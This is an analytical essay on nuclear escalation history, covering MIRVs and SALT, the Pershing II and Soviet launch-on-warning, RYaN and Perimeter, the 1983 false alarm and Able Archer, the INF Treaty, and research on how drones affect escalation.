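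Neither side raised MIRVs at the exploratory talks in Helsinki late in 1969. In Vienna the next April, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, but not on producing them, and insisted on inspections. This would have preserved the American lead in testing. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs, but not on testing them, without inspections, which would have let it catch up. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled Kissinger teasing him about wanting to ban something that only the Americans had. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American proposal to satisfy Congress and fail in Vienna.

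The SALT I agreements of May 1972 limited ABM systems and froze the number of missile launchers, but they did not limit warheads. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A country that could not build more launchers now had a reason to put more warheads on each one.

No one knows whether the Soviet government would have accepted a real ban. In his memoir, Smith jokes that a cynic might suspect both governments of cooperating to keep their MIRVs. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and tight ABM limits, and then persuaded the Soviet Union.

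The physicist Herbert York thought a ban on development would have failed anyway, because several programmes were leading to the same technology, including one for a rocket stage that could release multiple satellites. *The Origin of MIRV* replies that the Soviet Union released probes from orbiting spacecraft in the early 1960s, but that this did not lead it to develop MIRVs, and that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons". This seems right about deployment, which governments have to order and pay for, but research would have been harder to stop.

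### The fear for American silos

In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) cites estimates that each country had about 2,200 warheads on its ICBMs in 1975. By 1980 the American total had not changed and the Soviet total had reached 5,630, with more than 3,000 of them on 308 SS-18s.

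Western strategists thought the SS-18s could destroy 65% to 80% of American silos by aiming two warheads at each silo, with about 1,000 warheads left over. If the two warheads fail independently, those percentages imply that each warhead had a 41% to 55% chance of destroying its target. That is well below the 80% in the worked example, but it was still enough to cause alarm.

Some US officials were alarmed before the Soviet missiles were deployed. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history of the next round of talks, describes Schlesinger's fear that the Soviets would add MIRVs and better accuracy to their missiles' greater throw weight, the total load that a missile can carry. He told Kissinger in 1974 that a lead in MIRVs was worth little without accuracy and throw weight. But the Joint Chiefs considered a first strike on the Minuteman force "extremely difficult, if not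 impossible", and the Air Force, which operated the force, thought the threat greatly exaggerated.

On 3 December 1974 Kissinger briefed reporters on the Vladivostok talks, where the United States and the Soviet Union had provisionally agreed that each could put multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on up to 1,320 missiles. Looking back on 1969 and 1970, he said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

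Krepon does not accept this as a confession of ignorance. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), he writes that Kissinger and the other main participants knew MIRVs would lead to many more warheads, vulnerable land-based missiles and a faster arms race. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) cites a memo of 13 July 1970 in which Kissinger explained to Nixon how American ICBMs would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed. The memo and the 1969 prediction about the SS-9 are strong evidence for Krepon's view.

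Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger underestimated how quickly the Soviet programme would advance. The intelligence record is more mixed, because American analysts expected the first Soviet MIRVed ICBMs in 1971, several years too early, but were then surprised by how fast the missiles' accuracy improved.

Kissinger and Laird also had reasons for taking the risk. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year during the talks, and Kissinger considered MIRVs necessary to offset this buildup. Laird wrote in 1985 that MIRVs were the only feasible response because many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending. He added that they would leave the United States with more surviving warheads after a Soviet first strike.

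### Submarines and the case for silo-based missiles

The simple exchange leaves out submarines. American submarines at sea could have retaliated even if a Soviet attack had destroyed every Minuteman. MIRVs had made those submarines much more powerful, and the Poseidon programme gave the fleet more than 5,000 warheads. *The Origin of MIRV* cites Pentagon projections that submarines would hold 70% to 85% of the warheads surviving a Soviet attack in the mid-1980s. Analysts on the National Security Council staff concluded in 1972 that strategic stability would last even if the Minuteman force became vulnerable.

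Pentagon civilians answered that submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. Without the Minuteman force, a president might have had to choose between not retaliating and attacking Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American ones. This reply concerns how to fight a limited nuclear war, but it gives little reason to think a Soviet leader could have expected to survive one, since he would have had to rely on the Americans not to attack his cities. Submarines therefore weaken the claim that MIRVs made a first strike attractive, at least unless someone can track them, which AI might eventually make possible.

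Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, defends the silo-based missiles. In July 1969, after a long internal dispute, Soviet leaders chose a strategy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. Podvig argues that if a country expects to lose most of its missiles, it makes sense for each survivor to carry as many warheads as possible. He adds that a country already planning for such losses faces no pressure to "use them or lose them." He finds no evidence that the Soviet Union ever considered attacking American silos, and estimates that during the 1970s it could have destroyed only about 20% of them.

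The worked example partly supports him. The defender keeps 40 missiles in the ten-warhead case and 200 in the single-warhead case, but the 40 carry 400 warheads, twice as many as the 200. Ten warheads per missile is therefore better for a country that cares only about retaliating, but a country that compares the two forces after the attack sees its 400 warheads against the attacker's remaining 8,000. Whether MIRVs are stabilising in this example depends on which measure leaders use, and each side has to guess which one the other is using.

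American planners guessed at Soviet intentions from what they could see. *The Origin of MIRV* considers it "unquestionable" that Soviet ICBM policy emphasised counterforce, because the Soviet Union kept improving accuracy and quickly upgraded missiles already in service. Podvig's account of the internal debate is better evidence of what Soviet leaders intended in 1969, but the improvements gave the United States a reason to worry whatever their purpose.

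Podvig also writes that in the early 1980s, as missiles became more accurate, the Soviet plan to absorb an entire attack before responding looked less reliable. The Soviet Union prepared to fire after the first nuclear explosions on its territory but before the remaining warheads arrived. He considers this much safer than launch on warning, because a false alarm on a radar screen would not be enough to trigger a launch. But it left less time to think than waiting for the attack to end.

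This is some of the clearest evidence of a strategic effect in this case. Missiles that worked as designed led a rival to prepare to fire sooner. No nuclear war followed, so the harm was the added risk and the cost of larger arsenals. As in Schelling's model, the absence of war is weak evidence that the added risk was small.

### The return to single warheads

By 1983 Kissinger thought the only adequate solution was to eliminate multiple warheads. Meanwhile, the United States was preparing the Peacekeeper, a new ICBM with ten warheads, which would make each silo a more valuable target. The United States deployed only 50 and withdrew the last in 2005.

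The most ambitious attempt to reverse the deployment of MIRVs was START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993. It would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines, which are harder to attack. The treaty never took effect. Russia made its ratification conditional on the ABM Treaty remaining in force, and it abandoned START II in June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

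The United States later made the change on its own. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to leave one warhead on each Minuteman III, saying this would reduce the incentive for either side to strike first. The Air Force finished the work in June 2014. Russia, which had 331 ICBMs with about 1,100 warheads in 2010, did not follow.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed MIRVs within those totals. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the limits for a year after the treaty ended, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six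 months.

The United States and Russia could both add warheads to missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that about half of the 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs could carry three warheads, which would raise the total on American ICBMs from 400 to about 800. Some of the missiles would first need a new bus, the part that carries and releases the warheads, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. American submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500 warheads over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The Federation considers a maximum increase highly unlikely, but thinks it possible that some systems will get more warheads immediately and others gradually over the next few years.

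Adding warheads to the Minuteman force would give an attacker more to gain by striking first. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo can now destroy at most one warhead per silo, but could destroy up to three if each missile carried three. In February 2026, Admiral Rich Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, described the option as a source of additional resilience and said the decision belonged to the president. The number of warheads on the Sentinel, which the Air Force hopes to field in the early 2030s, is also undecided.

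On 3 March the Air Force tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles. *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that the Air Force had scheduled the test years earlier and ran similar tests with three re-entry vehicles in 2023 and 2024. The launch is therefore weak evidence of a new policy.

Any new limit now has to deal with China too. Krepon wrote that China had started to put multiple warheads on its missiles after a pause of three decades. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that Trump wants a treaty that includes China, but that China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks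 but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

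## Pershing II missiles and the Soviet response

MIRVs had made missile silos more vulnerable. The Pershing II, an American missile that began to arrive in West Germany in December 1983, threatened the command posts from which Soviet leaders would order a launch. The leaders feared that it could kill them before they could retaliate, an attack strategists call decapitation.

Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union prepared to fire its missiles on warning of an attack, told its spies to look for signs that one was coming, and built a system called Perimeter that could order retaliation if the leaders were dead. Two of these efforts began before NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy the Pershing II, although all three would make sense as responses to fast, accurate missiles.

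### A short flight and a disputed range

The US Army started developing the Pershing II in 1974 to replace the Pershing 1A, which could fly at most 740 km. According to *Pershing 2*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the new missile's guidance system compared radar returns with a map of the target area, and its warhead could manoeuvre as it approached.

The army did not plan to increase the Pershing's range until after the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Europe. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with former Soviet officials, conducted for the Pentagon. One of them, General Gelii Batenin, said the SS-20 was accurate and hard to destroy, and that it allowed Soviet planners to think about fighting across the whole depth of Europe. In 1979 NATO approved a Pershing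 II with a range of 1,800 km and a slower cruise missile, while offering to negotiate. Each side could therefore describe its own missiles as a response to the other's.

A CIA memo, *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), gives three reasons for Soviet alarm. The missile could hit the western Soviet Union. Warning sites on the Polish border would detect it only 8 to 10 minutes before impact. The missile could also destroy hardened targets such as buried command centres, so the Soviet Union had in effect wasted its long investment in bunkers. The memo suggests that the Soviets complained about range and flight time partly to avoid drawing attention to this last problem.

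Soviet leaders said similar things in private, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2018). In January 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told a West German politician that the missiles would reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for ICBMs launched from America. That October his defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told allied ministers that the missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike".

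According to *Pershing II Weapon System*, the missiles had a range of 1,800 km and could not have reached Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany. Soviet specialists estimated the range at 2,500 km, which would have been enough. Their estimate was not simply propaganda, because the missile's contractor had originally claimed that range and the Soviets knew it, according to the CIA memo. The United States kept the true range secret, so a cautious Soviet planner could not rule out the higher figure.

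Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defence department, reasoned that since the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. He also worried that NATO would have to fire them early in a war to avoid losing them to advancing Soviet troops.

### Launch on warning

General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described the timing of a launch on warning to Hines and Mishulovich in 1992. Satellites would detect American ICBMs about 30 minutes before impact. Radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before the first explosion. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and missiles in silos needed 60 seconds to get ready. Even if leaders took ten minutes to decide after radar confirmed the attack, the missiles would be ready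 to launch nearly three minutes before the first explosion.

That margin would disappear in an attack by Pershing IIs. If the missiles were first sighted eight minutes before impact, and the order and launch took 73 seconds, the leaders would have less than seven minutes to decide. If the whole flight took six minutes, as Andropov said, they would have less than five.

The Pershing II was not the reason the Soviet Union prepared to launch on warning. Korobushin said Soviet missiles could be launched this way by the mid-1970s, and the Pershing II made its first development flight only in November 1977. He attributed Soviet fears of a first strike to several American programmes, including more Minuteman missiles and MIRVs. Blair (2014), a specialist on nuclear command, writes that the Soviets were following an American lead.

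Soviet officials also disagreed about what their forces would have done. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet plan was to strike preemptively, because well-informed leaders doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack and retaliate. He described launch on warning as a less attractive fallback. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, said that preemption had been technically impossible until very recently and that the decision would have taken too long anyway. Podvig's account, in which the Soviet Union planned to wait for the first nuclear explosions, contradicts both Surikov's and Korobushin's. There is much stronger evidence that the Soviet Union could launch on warning than that it had a firm plan to do so.

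Kataev recalled that in the early 1980s, nearer the time of the Pershing's arrival, his department organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. The department considered this a "pre-wartime period", but Kataev did not link the shifts to any single weapon.

### RYaN

RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was an intelligence programme to detect preparations for a Western first strike. Andropov introduced the idea in 1981, when he headed the KGB. In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, such as finding out where governments would shelter in a war and how much blood the blood banks held.

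RYaN made sense as a response to shorter warning times. Radar might detect a missile only minutes before impact, but a spy might notice preparations days earlier. Under its instructions, RYaN was supposed to lengthen the "period of anticipation" the Soviet Union needed to retaliate. The National Security Archive interprets this to mean that the Soviet Union could strike first. NATO had already chosen the Pershing II when RYaN began, so the prospect of its deployment could have influenced the programme.

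Soviet fears also had other causes. Andropov's 1981 speeches concern Western preparations for war in general. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), stresses that senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941 and also feared accurate new American ICBMs and submarine missiles. Early in the Reagan administration, American aircraft flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute, apparently to make the Soviets feel vulnerable.

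Miles also doubts that RYaN could have given leaders much guidance in 1983. He describes it as a research project to analyse intelligence by computer. Its designers did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and the East German spy chief Markus Wolf considered it a waste of time. But some KGB officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks by October 1983. Miles may be right about the unfinished computer system, but the reports could still have done harm, especially because KGB stations had to send alarming information even when they doubted it. In 1990 an American intelligence review described a cycle in which anxious leaders asked for more reports and the reports made them more anxious. This cycle is close to Schelling's model of two warning systems, although the review's evidence that it happened is thin.

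### Perimeter

A country that fears decapitation can delegate, which means giving the decision to launch in advance to subordinates or to a machine. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the Soviet solution after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. On his account, Perimeter, which was also called Dead Hand, worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles, and it allows the station to act on its own.
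2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. A small team carries out some mechanical procedures.
4. Rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads take off automatically from those sites.
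5. For about 30 minutes they fly over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the order. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked what looked like an ordinary test of two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart. Blair reports that the first was a communications rocket that relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan.

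Accounts differ most about whether a person had to approve the launch. Korobushin said there was "no need for anyone to push a button", because light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the system. He added that the system stayed off except in a crisis. Surikov said he had designed such a trigger, but that Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized". Korobushin may have exaggerated to impress an American interviewer, or Surikov may not have known what happened later.

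Valery Yarynich, who helped to build Perimeter, gave a third version, which ABC News summarises in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* Officials first switched the system on. If its sensors then detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the political and military leaders, and treated silence as a signal to retaliate. But Yarynich told Thompson (2009) that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs, and that people in a bunker would make the final decision. Thompson was not very reassured, because those people would be soldiers trained to follow a checklist, alone underground with evidence that the enemy had just destroyed their country. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that doubts about retaliation encourage risky automation, and notes that accounts disagree even about whether the Soviet Union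 fully deployed Perimeter.

It seems more likely than not that the system included a human role. Two people who worked on it independently said that the leadership had rejected a fully automatic trigger, and Blair's account also includes a small team. If these accounts are right, the Soviet Union delegated part of the decision to a machine and the rest to a few junior people.

Fear of decapitation was clearly a motive for the system, but that fear predated the Pershing II. Blair says the Soviets devised the system in the 1970s so that a sudden strike could not paralyse their arsenal. Korobushin said that in 1977 they developed a better version of the American flying command posts, which could transmit launch orders. The 1984 test came eleven months after the first Pershings arrived, so the missile may have made the work more urgent, but engineers would have needed to test the system anyway.

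Politics helps explain the form of the Soviet response. American presidents dealt with the same danger by giving some generals and admirals authority to launch under certain conditions. Blair writes that Soviet leaders found this unacceptable because their political system depended on central control, so they dug deep bunkers and automated retaliation instead.

Perimeter may also have made a crisis safer in one respect. Thompson's sources told him that it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from firing too early, according to a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait to see whether a warning is real. In the earlier two-state game, this reduces the loss from waiting. But Perimeter could do little to deter an American first strike while the Americans did not know about it. It also added a way for a war to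 start by mistake, and Blair warned that this risk would grow in a crisis.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched ICBMs. The system was about a year old and gave at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided at once that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. Horowitz thinks that war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Miles, by contrast, argues that commanders who really expected an attack would have questioned such a quick dismissal.

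Both can be partly right. The commanders' calm is good evidence about that night, but it does not show how they would have reacted in a worse crisis or with less time. By Korobushin's figures, they could have waited about 16 minutes after a satellite alarm for radar to confirm or contradict it. A Pershing II would have reached its target by then.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that satellites give one false alarm a year and that radar mistakenly confirms one in a hundred of them. If leaders have time to wait for the radar, they will face a confirmed false alarm about once a century. If a shorter missile flight time means they must decide on the satellite report alone, they will face a false alarm every year. A routine fault could then lead to war, even though the satellites are no less reliable than before.

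### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Many histories repeat his claim that the world came close to nuclear war.

American assessments differed on how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. A May 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that they did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board re-examined the evidence in 1990, after a retiring intelligence chief, Leonard Perroots, complained that the danger had been underestimated. The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning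 to. It also thought that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned about a real attack, but admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

The National Security Archive thinks Soviet documents and interviews support the board's view. Western intelligence had reported that Soviet forces stopped most flights and moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them. General Viktor Yesin, who served in the missile forces, recalled a combat alert and said the chief of the General Staff was in a protected command post. Eight days after the exercise, Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. But the Archive finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, and Yesin said he had known NATO was only holding an exercise.

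Miles rejects the war-scare account after studying archives from several former Soviet allies. East German officers knew the outline of the Able Archer exercise beforehand, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet bloc ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, which would be unlikely if it feared a disguised attack. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed domestic matters.

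Defenders of the war-scare account reply that Andropov was governing from his hospital bed, so important discussions might not appear in the minutes. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that several officials who would have taken part in such discussions denied there had been a scare. Many Russian records remain closed, but Miles seems right that the Soviet leadership did not come close to launching. It may still have been tense. Batenin, who thought he would have recognised a NATO order to fire, could not remember a tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

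Able Archer is weak evidence about the Pershing II. The exercise involved the older Pershing 1A, which had a range far short of Moscow, and the first Pershing IIs arrived a month later. At most, their expected arrival added to the general tension.

### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including the Pershing II and the SS-20. Removing the Pershing II was a more direct solution than improving it, because a more accurate or more reliable missile would only have made the Soviet command posts more vulnerable.

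Hermann judged that the treaty made crises more stable, especially for the Soviet Union, because the Pershing II could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. NATO's headquarters in Europe also became safer. Batenin said that by 1987 many on the General Staff thought they finally had everything they needed for their large offensive plan, just as Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, gave up the missiles it relied on.

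The deployment may also have helped produce the treaty. Mentzer, in an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reports widespread agreement that the deployment was crucial in bringing the Soviet Union to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists considers the missile's range and accuracy major reasons the Soviets sought the agreement. As with mobilisation in 1914, a step that frightened a rival could also make it more willing to bargain. This counts in favour of the deployment, though Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting disarmament, and the negotiations could have failed while the missiles stayed in place.

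The treaty did not cover submarine missiles or ICBMs, so some danger of decapitation remained. It also left in place what the Soviet Union had built in response. Blair found in 1993 that Russia was still modernising Perimeter and keeping it ready for use.

The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that violated it. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations too. Since then, no treaty has prevented either country from basing missiles like the Pershing II in Europe.

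## Drones and the steps of the escalation ladder

MIRVed missiles and the Pershing II made crises more dangerous because of what they could destroy. Drones affect escalation mainly because nobody is on board. A government that sends one into danger doesn't risk a pilot, so it may use force more readily. It may also find it easier to hold back if an enemy shoots the drone down. Drones could therefore make it easier to step onto the escalation ladder, while adding a low step where both sides can stop.

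Russia's behaviour in 2015 illustrates how shooting down a drone can be a lower step on the escalation ladder than shooting down a crewed aircraft. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, and announced sanctions against Turkey. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls the milder response to losing a drone "remote-controlled restraint".

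### Whether cheaper force leads to more force

Fearon's bargaining model gives a reason to worry about weapons that lower the cost of fighting. In the earlier example, each side had an even chance of winning and war cost each 0.1, so both preferred any share between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If drones reduce one state's cost to 0.02, that state will fight rather than accept less than 0.48, and the range of peaceful settlements shrinks by two fifths. Lin-Greenberg concedes this point in his 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, according to a critical review by Alnajar.

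Iran may have behaved this way towards Pakistan. In June 2017 Pakistani fighter jets shot down an Iranian drone deep inside Pakistan, one of several incursions that year. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, notes that Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have flown such missions but had rarely sent them across the border. These were intelligence flights, though, so they offer little evidence about strikes.

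In the same study, his doctoral dissertation, he asked 78 American officers whether they would recommend attacking a chemical weapons plant in a hostile state. Everyone read that success was moderately likely and that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the force on its way. Only the type of force varied. He later put the same question to 303 members of the public.

| Force | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch |
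|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% (2 of 25) | 61% |
| Crewed bomber | 31% (8 of 26) | 52% |
| Drone | 63% (17 of 27) | 57% |

The officers' answers fit the theory well, even in such small groups. The public's answers did not, since the differences between the three types of force could have been due to chance. In a second public survey, people did prefer drones, but they cared more about winning. When success was likely, 77% approved of a drone attack and 53% of a ground attack. When success was unlikely, only 40% approved of the drone attack.

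Other researchers doubt that drones affect public support. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would face unusual danger. People who read about a drone strike may therefore imagine a different conflict from people who read about troops, which makes the two groups' answers hard to compare. When McDonald and Walsh repeated and extended an earlier experiment that had found a preference for drones, they found no difference in support between drones and troops. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the result as a failure to replicate.

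Drones can also remove a legal obstacle to using force, because they have no crew to put at risk. The US War Powers Resolution requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days if Congress has not authorised them. On 2 September 2025 the United States began attacking boats suspected of smuggling drugs, and by 2 November it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, according to Just Security. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* quotes a senior official who said the strikes were not "hostilities". Drones had carried out most of them, and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any Americans. Just Security considers the argument wrong and dangerous. The episode is good evidence that officials will use the absence of risk to escape a limit on force. But smugglers' boats could hardly have threatened a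 crewed jet either, so it is weaker evidence that officials would have left the boats alone without drones.

Lawfare cites figures showing that 16 states used drones in 2018 and 40 in 2023, and argues that drones make it cheaper for foreign governments to intervene in civil wars. These counts don't show whether drone strikes add to the total or replace strikes that pilots would otherwise have flown.

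In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argued that drones would not be decisive in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. This argument applied better to the large, slow drones of the time than to the cheap ones that Russia and Ukraine now launch by the hundred. It is also consistent with drones making small operations more frequent, since governments do not undertake those to win wars.

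Governments sometimes want to take a risk to show resolve, and sending a drone shows less resolve because it puts no crew in danger. In Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019), Lin-Greenberg describes wargame players who could send either a crewed B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. Drones therefore seem most likely to increase the use of force in small operations where the main deterrent is the risk that a pilot will be killed or captured.

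### Holding back after a loss

Lin-Greenberg tested the other effect with a wargame in November 2017. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, which acted as planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia fires a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost an MC-12 and the four people on board. Everything else was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

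None of the four drone teams proposed a military strike, while all three of the others did. The drone teams preferred measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, threatening sanctions or sending fighters to escort the next drone. One officer concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." However, one drone team had at first agreed to destroy the missile site before settling for a show of force, and several players worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

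Two of the teams that lost a crew sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, and an army colonel said "the gloves are off". Even these teams tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit a single missile launcher from friendly airspace, and another picked aircraft hangars because few people were likely to be inside.

Seven teams is a very small sample. If three of them would have proposed strikes regardless of what they had lost, the chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the players were all American and faced no live opponent, and presidents have political worries that planners do not.

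The game also changed two things at once, since losing the crewed aircraft meant losing four lives. To separate them, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 officers about a similar shootdown and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Even when the pilot survived, officers favoured a stronger response than they did for a drone. This is consistent with Israel's response in February 2018, when Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 whose pilot survived. Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, according to Alnajar.

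The best-known real case was on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tensions were already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. "We had nobody in the drone", he told reporters, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". American forces prepared to strike Iranian sites that night, but Trump called off the attack. He said the next day that he did so because a general expected about 150 deaths, which Trump thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

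The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the drone's lack of a crew with preventing a wider war. That is plausible but a little too simple. The government still prepared a strike, and Trump said he cancelled it because it was expected to kill 150 Iranians. The two explanations are connected, since that many deaths might have looked proportionate if Iran had killed Americans. Six months later, a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq and a crowd attacked the US embassy in Baghdad. Trump then ordered the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

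### An easier target

A government that expects little retaliation for shooting down a drone has less reason to hold its fire. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, asked 259 members of the American public about several versions of a territorial dispute. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports that 72% would shoot down a foreign drone in the disputed area, but only 45% would shoot down a crewed aircraft. If the other country shot down one of their own drones, 23% would respond by shooting down its next military aircraft, compared with 64% if it shot down one of their crewed aircraft.

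Lin-Greenberg found a similar difference when his teams faced an attack aircraft flying towards an American base. Teams that faced a crewed jet wondered whether its pilot was lost or defecting, and looked for ways to avoid killing him. Teams that faced a drone more often assumed that the enemy had sent it deliberately, and moved faster towards shooting it down. A fighter pilot on one team pointed out that warning shots would be useless because the drone had no pilot on board to see them. Removing the crew therefore removed the warning shot as a step on the ladder, as well as adding a step.

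Real incidents have followed the same pattern. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. But when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

Many players assumed that the enemy would care as little about losing a drone as they would, which could be a serious mistake. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to respond more strongly if it keeps losing drones, especially if it has few to spare. The CNAS survey found that people in India were much more willing than Americans to escalate after losing a drone. Among the 263 Indian respondents, willingness to escalate after losing a drone was not statistically significantly different from willingness to escalate after losing a crewed aircraft.

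### Drones against nuclear forces

Remote-controlled restraint concerns drones that an enemy shoots down. It does not cover how a country will respond when drones get through, and some now reach targets connected with nuclear weapons. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, uses the term entanglement for the growing overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. It includes weapons that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or communications, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. His 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* focuses on threats to warning and command systems. A country might attack one of these systems to win a conventional battle, and its enemy might think a nuclear attack was coming. Trinkunas and Lin consider this mistake especially likely early in a war.

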